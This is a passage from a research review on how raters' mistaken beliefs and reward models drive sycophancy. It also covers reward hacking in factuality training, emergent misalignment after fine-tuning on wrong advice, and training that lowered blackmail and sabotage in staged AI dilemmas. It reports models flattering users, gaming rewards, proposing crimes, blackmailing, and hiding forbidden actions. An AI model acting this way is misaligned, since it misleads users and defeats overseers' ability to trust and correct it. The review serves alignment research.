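Raters' preference for agreement is hard to separate from their beliefs, because it may depend on them. Some of the evidence for this preference comes from Chatbot Arena. When users' claims were valid, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable answer was favoured by 21.8 percentage points if the users seemed to want validation, and by 13.4 points if they invited criticism. So what people want from a conversation seems to influence their votes even when they have their facts right. But some raters may prefer agreeable answers because they trust them more. *A Rational Analysis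 of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A rater who prefers agreeable answers for this reason is making a factual mistake, and might stop preferring them after learning how often they are wrong.

The most direct way to test whether a false belief affects raters' labels is to correct the belief and count how many labels change. No published study appears to have done this, though the experiment would be simple to run. Raters would label pairs such as the antibiotic one, read a leaflet about colds, and label the pairs again. A control group would do the same with a leaflet of equal length about something else. If 30% of labels changed in the first group and 12% in the control group, the correction would account for about 18 percentage points of the change. A rater might keep a label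 because they like medicine or because they distrust the leaflet, so the experimenters should also ask raters, before and after they read it, how likely they think recovery is with and without the antibiotic.

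## Tests of reward models: which factual errors they learn

A reward model may reproduce raters' mistakes, avoid them by using what it learned before it was trained on their ratings, or add mistakes of its own. Researchers can investigate this by having the model score answers they know to be true or false and comparing the scores.

### Why optimisation can increase agreement with false claims

Suppose a user with a cold writes that antibiotics will help. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the mistake, and let r be the reward model's score. Developers usually train the language model to raise its average score while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of such training:

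π_β(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the model gave answer y before training, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's answers, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore makes high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer.

The chance of agreement after training is the average of A under the new probabilities:

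E_β[A] = E₀[A × e^(βr)] / Z

Subtracting the original chance, E₀[A], and using the fact that Z = E₀[e^(βr)], we get

E_β[A] − E₀[A] = (E₀[A × e^(βr)] − E₀[A] × E₀[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov₀(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Z is always positive, so training increases agreement with the false claim exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with e^(βr), that is, when e^(βr) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

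For a simple case, suppose the model has only two possible answers and agrees 30% of the time before training. A reward model that fits the mistaken rater's choices scores the agreeing answer 2 points above the correction, and one that fits the corrected rater's choices scores it 2 points below. With β = 0.5, the mistaken rater's scores give the agreeing answer a weight of e¹, or about 2.72, and the correction a weight of 1. Z is then 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.52, and the chance of agreement rises to 0.82 / 1.52, or 54%. The covariance formula gives the same rise of 24 percentage points, as 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52. Other values of β give:

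| β | Agreement, mistaken rater's scores | Agreement, corrected rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 14% |
| 1 | 76% | 5% |
| 2 | 96% | 1% |

The effect also depends on the original model's confidence. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the mistaken rater's scores would raise that rate to less than 3% at β = 0.5. A model with high confidence in the facts therefore has some protection against a bad reward model, at least while the optimisation is weak.

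When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies to

change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (mean score of agreeing answers − mean score of correcting answers)

where p is the original chance of agreement. For β = 0.1 this gives 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 2, or 4.2 percentage points, compared with the exact figure of 4.4. Under weak optimisation, then, one only has to know which kind of answer scores higher on average.

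That shortcut can fail when the optimisation is stronger. Suppose half the original answers agree, and each scores 1. The other half are corrections, of which nine in ten score 0 and the rest explain the mistake so well that they score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher mean, 1 against 0.5, and at β = 0.1 agreement rises slightly, to 51%. At β = 1 it falls to 15%, because the exponential gives the excellent corrections much more weight. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high scores can make agreement rise even when corrections have the higher mean.

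Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling, in which a developer leaves the model unchanged, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The change in agreement is N × Cov₀(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so if the agreeing answer in the example scores even 0.01 higher than the correction, the developer keeps it unless all N draws are corrections. The chance of agreement is 76% with four draws and 99.7% with sixteen.

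### From labels to a reward gap

The gap between the two mean scores comes from the labels on pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters and there is unlimited data, the gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. The mistaken rater's 88% corresponds to log-odds of 2, which is the gap in the example.

Averaging log-odds is different from averaging percentages. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of pairs, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores agreeing answers slightly lower on average. The win rates that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, such as 58% for answers that wrongly agree in HH-RLHF, are therefore not enough to tell whether a reward model trained on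 those labels will favour agreement.

We also can't tell from a positive gap why raters chose as they did. They may like supportive answers or share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since people who put a misconception into a prompt usually believe it. A simple test would be to have each prompt's writer and an independent rater label the same pairs of answers, then train a reward model on each set of labels.

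### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure the gap in real reward models, Shapira and colleagues took questions from standard factual benchmarks and added pressure from the user. The user either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

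On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake had a higher average score than answers that corrected it. The share was similar for three reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. These reward models usually scored the correction higher, but training on their scores would push a model towards the user's mistake on a large minority of questions.

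The figure is rough because the instructions to support the user may have produced warmer or more confident answers. The researchers didn't control for length or strength of sentiment, so some of the gap may reflect style. One of the prompts shown in the paper asks for the model's favourite colour, so it contains no error to correct. The reward models are also small, and Shapira and colleagues note that companies often use much larger ones.

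They then tested whether the gap predicted the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N sampling with a different language model, which had no instructions to agree or correct. As N grew, agreement with the user rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. A pattern like this was likely, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But the test also showed that a gap measured on artificial answers predicted the trend in answers another model wrote naturally. That model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

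As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)}

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the two-answer example, λ is 2, the exact size of the gap, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty doesn't remove the agreement that was there before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that it changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't try it out. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

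To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know which of the user's claims are false and to detect agreement reliably, even in answers unlike those used to build the detector. The method therefore uses information from outside the preference data to correct raters' beliefs, much as Lang and Forré's method needs a model of what raters believe.

### Factual questions in RewardBench 2

Reward models also make factual mistakes when no user is pressing them to agree. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested over 100 models on 1,865 prompts, 475 of them about factual accuracy. The factual prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers collected ordinary answers to them, along with answers from models told to make subtle mistakes. Two language models independently judged each answer's accuracy, and an answer was labelled only if they agreed. The researchers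 checked a sample themselves.

For each prompt, a model has to pick the one accurate answer out of four. Guessing would give a score of 25%. These are some of the published results:

| Model | Kind | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | Language model as judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 82.7% |
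| Malik and colleagues' model, Llama 3.1 70B | Reward model | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 75.5% |
| Malik and colleagues' model, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 74.3% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 69.9% |

More recent listings are only slightly higher. Wizwand's *reward model evaluation*, an undated web page of benchmark results, gives 88.2% as the best factuality score, so the best listed model still picks an inaccurate answer about one time in eight. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 models and marks the benchmark as not yet saturated.

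Judging by the scores, a reward model's factual knowledge seems to come from both the underlying language model and the training data. Malik and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model beat their 8-billion-parameter one by 7 points, as one would expect if much of the knowledge comes from the language model. Skywork-Reward-V2, whose annotators had to use a search engine for factual questions, scored nearly 15 points above the earlier Skywork model of the same size, although the two versions differ in more than fact-checking.

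However, the benchmark can't detect a factual error that both judging models make. If both treated antibiotics as a cure for colds, the benchmark would count the answer recommending them as accurate and mark down a reward model that preferred the correct answer. Malik and colleagues found that even a reward model that scored well could give much worse training results when it and the model being trained came from different families.

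### Truth and political slant

Training a reward model only on facts might keep raters' preferences out of it. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) describes reward models trained this way on four collections of true and false statements, covering scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and very obvious facts written by language models. The researchers trained models of three sizes on each collection and ran each of the 12 combinations five times with different splits of the data. They then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic.

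On average, left-leaning statements scored higher in 11 of the 12 cases, and the difference was usually larger for larger models. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also scored left-leaning statements higher. But the truth-trained models weren't trained on raters' political preferences, so those preferences can't be the direct cause of these models' slant.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the slant. The first was political content in the training data, but this made up only about 2% of the misconceptions and under 1% of the other collections, and the slant remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones share a style. If both used the word "not" more often, for example, a model could confuse them. A very simple model that used only short sequences of words reproduced the slant on the obvious facts,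 but its results had no clear relationship to the slant on the other three collections, so style may explain part of the result.

A third explanation is that the left-leaning statements in the sample contained more true claims. This is plausible for climate change, where some right-leaning statements may deny well-established facts. But if it were the main cause, the truth-trained models should lean furthest left on topics like climate change. The paper's regression estimates add up to a left lean of about 0.07 on climate change and 0.23 on labour unions, and a right lean of 0.15 on the death penalty. People's views on unions and the death penalty depend heavily on values, so differences in factual accuracy probably don't explain the whole pattern.

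The reward models may also have picked up associations from the text their underlying language models were first trained on. If scientific writing and left-leaning opinion often appear together in that text, a model that learns to reward one might reward the other. Fulay and colleagues mention knowledge from this earlier training as a possible influence but do not determine the cause. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made one side sound more reasonable. The reward models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

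Whichever explanation is right, a score that developers intended to measure only truth also ranked statements about what governments ought to do. Using it as a reward would push a language model towards some political values that nobody had chosen.

### Errors from raters and errors from the model

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) offer a way to separate the biases that reward models inherit from those they add. They used a language model to rewrite ordinary answers so that one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) became stronger while the rest stayed as similar as possible. People and reward models then chose between the two versions of each answer. If both favour a feature equally often, the reward model may have inherited the preference, but if only the reward model favours it, the model has added the preference itself.

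People mildly disliked the five features, but a reward model tended to favor them. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning, averaged over the five, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of comparisons.

The averages combine very different cases. People preferred lists, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those comparisons, so the models seem to have learned that preference from people. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time and favoured the rewritten answer much more often than people did. A reward model might exaggerate a weak pattern in its training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had picked it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because jargon often came with better content, but a network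 can learn to treat the jargon itself as a sign of quality.

Vagueness matters most for factual accuracy. An answer that says exercise "supports health" is harder to refute than one that explains how it reduces the risk of diabetes. A reward model that favours vague answers lets a language model avoid factual errors without learning more facts.

The reward models picked the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, which suggests that they added little to the overall rate of sycophancy. But they disagreed with the human majority in about 41% of comparisons, so they favoured sycophantic answers on different questions than people did. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with a language model could therefore increase sycophancy, even if the model knows more facts.

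Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models by adding training pairs in which an answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the reward models already favored it slightly less than people did. The repair suits errors that the model adds, but agreement with raters is the wrong target for errors inherited from them. The test used only 100 comparisons for each feature, and the judges saw only single questions in English.

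### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A reward that favours agreement has already affected a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

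OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

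The mean-gap condition suggests how adding a useful signal can lead training to increase agreement with false claims. Suppose the main signal scores such agreement 1 point below correction, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the developer multiplies the thumbs signal by a weight w and adds it to the main signal, the total gap is −1 + 2w. Training then reduces agreement at w = 0.4 but increases it at w = 0.6. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish the weights or separate the thumbs signal's effect from that of the other changes.

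The person who clicks the thumbs-up button usually wrote the prompt too, and Shapira and colleagues expect labels to be most biased in that situation. The episode fits their conjecture but doesn't test it, because nobody compared these users with independent raters.

OpenAI's checks before the release failed for a related reason. The new model did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. The new reward signal also came from users, so their response was poorly suited to finding its faults. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release.

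### Scoring truth separately

If preference labels mix what people like with what they believe, developers could score factual accuracy on its own and combine the two scores afterwards. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system of this kind:

total score = preference score + factuality score + score for following instructions

The preference score comes from an ordinary reward model called ArmoRM. To check facts, a language model finds the factual differences between two answers, writes questions that would settle them, gathers evidence and scores both answers. A separate step decides which checks a prompt needs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each system chose the better answer, on two benchmarks that include factual mistakes:

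| System | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| With checks, using GPT-4o mini's own knowledge | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 |
| With checks, using a search engine | 84.2 | 59.7 | 60.7 |

On the hard questions, ArmoRM did worse than chance, so the checks corrected a tendency to choose the wrong answer. The step-by-step procedure seems to matter, because asking the language model for a single factuality score instead reduced the combined RM-Bench result from 73.1% to 54.0%. Surprisingly, the search engine didn't help. Peng and colleagues suggest that it returned irrelevant material. Without it, the factuality score depends entirely on what another language model believes.

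They also used the system, with a smaller language model doing the checks, to choose training data. On a trivia benchmark, a model answered 54.8% of questions correctly before training, 51.6% after training on pairs chosen by ArmoRM, and 55.3% after training on pairs chosen with the checks. The checks mainly prevented preference training from making the model less accurate on this benchmark. The gain was larger on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the model scored 39.5% before training, 44.4% with ArmoRM and 48.5% with the checks.

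Adding the preference and factuality scores can still rank a false answer above a true one. Peng and colleagues gave each score a weight of 1. With those weights, if the preference score favours the antibiotic answer by 2 points, and the factuality score is 0 for that answer and 1 for the correction, the antibiotic answer wins by 1 point. The correction wins only if the factuality score has a weight above 2. Fact-checking can't determine the right weight, because that depends on how much a pleasant answer is worth compared with a true one.

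Another approach is to use a verifiable reward, which a program can compute by checking the answer. This works well when a question has one right answer or when tests can show whether code runs, but it is harder to apply to long answers about the world. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-created five methods for training models to be accurate and compared them using the same 8-billion-parameter language model. None clearly beat the original model overall. One method had the highest precision on biographies only because its answers were about one sentence long, with an average of 0.4 supported claims.

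A method called FactGRPO illustrates the problem with the rewards. Its main term is

S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that the evidence supports. An answer with 6 supported claims out of 10 scores 6/11, or 0.55. Adding ten true claims about something else raises this to 16/21, or 0.76, although the answer is no more accurate about the question. The reward also has a term for relevance, but Amatya and colleagues found that it contributed little and that the total reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

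They describe this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. Their evidence that the reward allows it is stronger than their evidence that training caused it. About 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contained irrelevant true claims, which was at the bottom of the 36–46% range for methods that answered at length.

A reward for accuracy can also include a judgement about how bad mistakes are. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, so it should decline unless p is above two thirds. If a wrong answer scored −4 instead, the threshold would be five sixths. The evidence doesn't determine the threshold, just as it didn't for Rudner's inspector of drugs and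 belt buckles.

It would be premature to conclude that factuality training can't work, because Amatya and colleagues used less training than the original papers and trained each method only once. Their measure of accuracy is also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed on a verdict, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 percentage points for methods that gave long answers, more than the differences between those methods.

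Debate deals with a judge who can't spot errors unaided. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose an answer and another criticise or endorse it, after which a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The table gives the change that the critic made to macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that counts success at recognising correct and incorrect answers equally:

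| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. The last two changes could easily be due to chance. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7–10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, which is useful because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

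Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two cases without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models. The tasks also had answers that a program could check, which most medical advice does not. If a critic believes that antibiotics cure colds, it will endorse the antibiotic answer, and the judge will have even more reason to reward that answer.

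## Training experiments: whether changing a model's beliefs changes its values

A language model stores medical facts and values in the same weights, so training aimed at one may change the other. The cleanest test would be to teach a model something false about antibiotics and then check whether it still valued patients' recovery. Researchers have come close to this by fine-tuning models, which means training finished models further on small, specialised datasets. The models' behaviour often changed far more than the new facts could justify, but it is less clear whether any of their beliefs changed.

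### Wrong advice and broad misconduct

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether ordinary wrong advice has the same effect. The study covered eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, a language model wrote 6,000 questions and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on one set of answers, and then asked them 44 other questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards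 people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

All the wrong-advice datasets produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Copies of GPT-4o without safety training reacted in much the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on removing that training. Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for being inaccurate, without giving it wrong answers to copy, and it became misaligned on several subjects.

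A dataset that is only partly wrong can also cause misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers in a health advice dataset were wrong, while in a coding dataset, 75% of the examples had to be insecure code.

### A false belief or a different speaker

A false belief about brake fluid doesn't give anyone a reason to rob a bank, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training changed which kind of person the model writes as. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, including villains and cranks, and some of them are more likely than others to give wrong advice. Anthropic's *persona selection model* is a similar account, in which later training selects and refines one character, the assistant, from the many that a model has learned to imitate.

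A small calculation with invented numbers shows why steady wrongness suggests bad intentions more than ignorance. Suppose a reader sees ten wrong answers in a row and considers three kinds of speaker:

| Speaker | Initial probability | Chance of a wrong answer | Probability after ten wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 90% | 2% | almost 0 |
| Honest but confused | 9% | 50% | 1.4% |
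| Ill-intentioned | 1% | 95% | 98.6% |

A confused speaker would have got some answers right by now. But the calculation can't fully explain the misalignment. It would favour confusion over malice if only a quarter of the answers were wrong, yet training GPT-4o on health advice with that share of wrong answers was enough to misalign it.

Other findings also favour the speaker explanation. After o3-mini had learned to give wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT", which suggests the model was playing a part. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on the same code framed as educational. The first training step on the plain version pushed a 14-billion-parameter model more strongly towards broad misalignment than the first step on the educational version.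 The code was the same, so the difference must come from what the framing implies about whoever wrote it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates the features behind emergent misalignment, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably misalign a model, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. The documents describe villains, whereas the questions and answers put the content in the assistant's own voice. The two formats also differ in style, because a language model wrote the questions and answers, so style may account for some of the difference in results.

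Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples removed nearly all the broad misalignment. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the misalignment to 0.5%, even though health advice can't correct mistakes about code. After longer training, the model that received health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that received secure code, so its general character had recovered better than its coding.

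Training on facts can shift a model's character even when the facts are neither false nor harmful. In December 2025, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds. The models then answered unrelated questions as if they were living in the 19th century, and cited the telegraph as a recent invention. Another dataset held 90 personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, none of which is harmful or identifies him by itself. A model trained on them took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. In the second case, inferring who was speaking seems to have led the model to adopt that person's values.

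The bird experiment is harder to interpret, because the model might have lost track of the date or might be imitating a Victorian naturalist. Giving the model a reason to step out of character could help distinguish the two, since it should then get the year right only if it was imitating. Most research on emergent misalignment measures conduct, not beliefs of this sort. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning may move the assistant towards a darker character, damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct, or do both. A model damaged in this way might express bad values without having acquired any stable ones.

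On balance, these experiments are strong evidence that training a model on factual answers can corrupt its values, but weak evidence that false beliefs about cars or medicine do so. This distinction may not help developers much, because they teach facts through text, and a model can also learn from that text what sort of speaker would write it.

### How far the change spreads

Nadaf's results suggest that developers may not be able to keep the narrow lesson without the broad change. Blocking a small set of directions in the model's internal activity throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. But blocking the first set also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach.

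Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, had more success. They trained five models to give unsafe advice in one field and measured how often it appeared in others. The two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in another field) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A smaller β means that unsafe advice elsewhere rises more slowly as the model learns to give it in the trained field. From medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, a single line fitted all five models closely. Learning rates, the length of training and standard ways of limiting a model's changes mostly moved models along the line without tilting it.

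Restricting training to certain layers did change the slope. For medicine and repairs, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If α were −1 in both cases (an invented figure), a model that gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 42% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. So developers can partly control how far unsafe advice spreads, though the line predicted new models less accurately than it fitted the ones used to draw it.

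The method did not work for sycophancy. A model that learned to flatter users about legal questions flattered them about as often on finance and sport, whichever layers the researchers trained. So if raters share users' misconceptions in one field, a model trained on their ratings may learn to agree with users in other fields too.

How closely a trained persona resembles the model's usual character also seems to matter. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers first used 8,000 pieces of ordinary web text to teach a model to respond under an assigned persona as it would without one. They then trained it to exploit flaws in its reward under that persona. For a persona called Competitor, a measure of how far the habit stayed confined to the persona was 2.0 points, compared with 34.6 for a model that skipped the first stage. So a habit confined to one persona may not stay confined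 after later training.

### Identities that change how a model handles evidence

Values can also influence beliefs. People tend to scrutinise evidence less when it suits their politics, which psychologists call *motivated reasoning*. A standard test uses figures that are easy to misread. Suppose crime fell in 200 of 300 cities that banned handguns and in 80 of 100 that did not. Crime fell in more of the cities with a ban, but at a lower rate, 67% compared with 80%. People who favour a ban are more likely to compare only the counts, which seem to support it.

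In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Dash, Reymond and colleagues gave eight language models political and social identities, then tested how they judged news headlines and scientific evidence. Models with a political identity were up to 90% more likely to read gun-control evidence correctly when the right answer suited that identity. Assigned identities also made models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Instructions meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

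Those figures are the largest effects, not typical ones, and they have the same ambiguity as the bird names. Someone who tells a model to answer as a conservative is arguably asking for a conservative's mistakes too. If the model still reads the table correctly when it drops the role, its beliefs haven't changed. The experiment still shows that users can't rely on a model's factual answers staying the same when its role changes.

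Other studies measure political stance, which is less directly related to belief. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used 200,000 invented persona descriptions with seven open models and found broader, more polarised shifts in the larger ones. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates the effects of the user's identity, the user's opinions and the model's role, which such work can easily confuse. The same design would suit questions with right answers, where a shift would count as an error.

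Something like a value can change which facts a model states, even when the model hasn't been given a persona. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *Circuits Updates*) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 factual questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When the researchers added a sentence saying the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to a feature associated with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Weakening that one feature raised accuracy to 93%.

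The model therefore still had the information it needed. Its aversion to helping with harm changed its answer but apparently not its knowledge, much as a person might give wrong directions to someone carrying a knife. This suggests that a model's beliefs can be kept independent of its values, but also that asking a model about its beliefs is an unreliable way to measure them.

### Teaching values with documents

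Anthropic has deliberately used the link between facts and character. Its earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI about to be shut down learns of an engineer's affair and can blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

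These documents were meant to change the models' beliefs. Kutasov and colleagues think the models had learned from science fiction what to expect of an AI in a dramatic situation, and relied on those expectations in situations where they had little safety training. The documents gave the models different expectations. The models learned the same material less well when it was rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suspect that models treat documents as a source of knowledge, but that training on chats in which an assistant states unfamiliar facts might teach them that assistants make things up.

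In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then gave them identical fine-tuning. They found that the models could still end up with different values. Evidently, the same examples of conduct can affect a model's values differently depending on what it already believes about the reasons for that conduct.

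Reasons also mattered when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 directly on conduct. The rates below are averages over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant also reasons about its values | about 3% |
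| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice dataset was 28 times smaller than the larger set of dilemmas and much less like the tests. Training on it also gave better results on a broader audit. Its quality depended on having a model rewrite each answer to fit the constitution; without that step, the rate was 19%.

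The new beliefs may not have given the models new values. A model might have wanted all along to act as the assistant character would, and only learned more about that character. Its conduct would then change for the same reason that the mistaken rater stops wanting antibiotics, and its underlying aim would stay the same. Some evidence fits this explanation. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After the document training, models also gave different answers when asked what they thought and what Claude thought, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. They had learned facts about Claude's values without fully adopting them. If a model behaves well because it believes it is Claude, a prompt that convinces it otherwise could change its conduct too.

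Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement survived later reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used these methods on its released models since Opus 4.5. But the experiments used only a limited set of tests on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers don't expect the methods to stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward. They also found that training on near-copies of a test fixes little beyond that test. Later in the year, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that researchers need to look inside models partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. The incidents are a reason not to rely on staged tests alone, though they don't by themselves show that training on documents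 failed.

### Separate directions inside the network

Values and beliefs that share weights could still change independently if the network represented them along different directions in its internal activity. Researchers find these directions by comparing the activity on contrasting sentences, then test them by strengthening or removing them.

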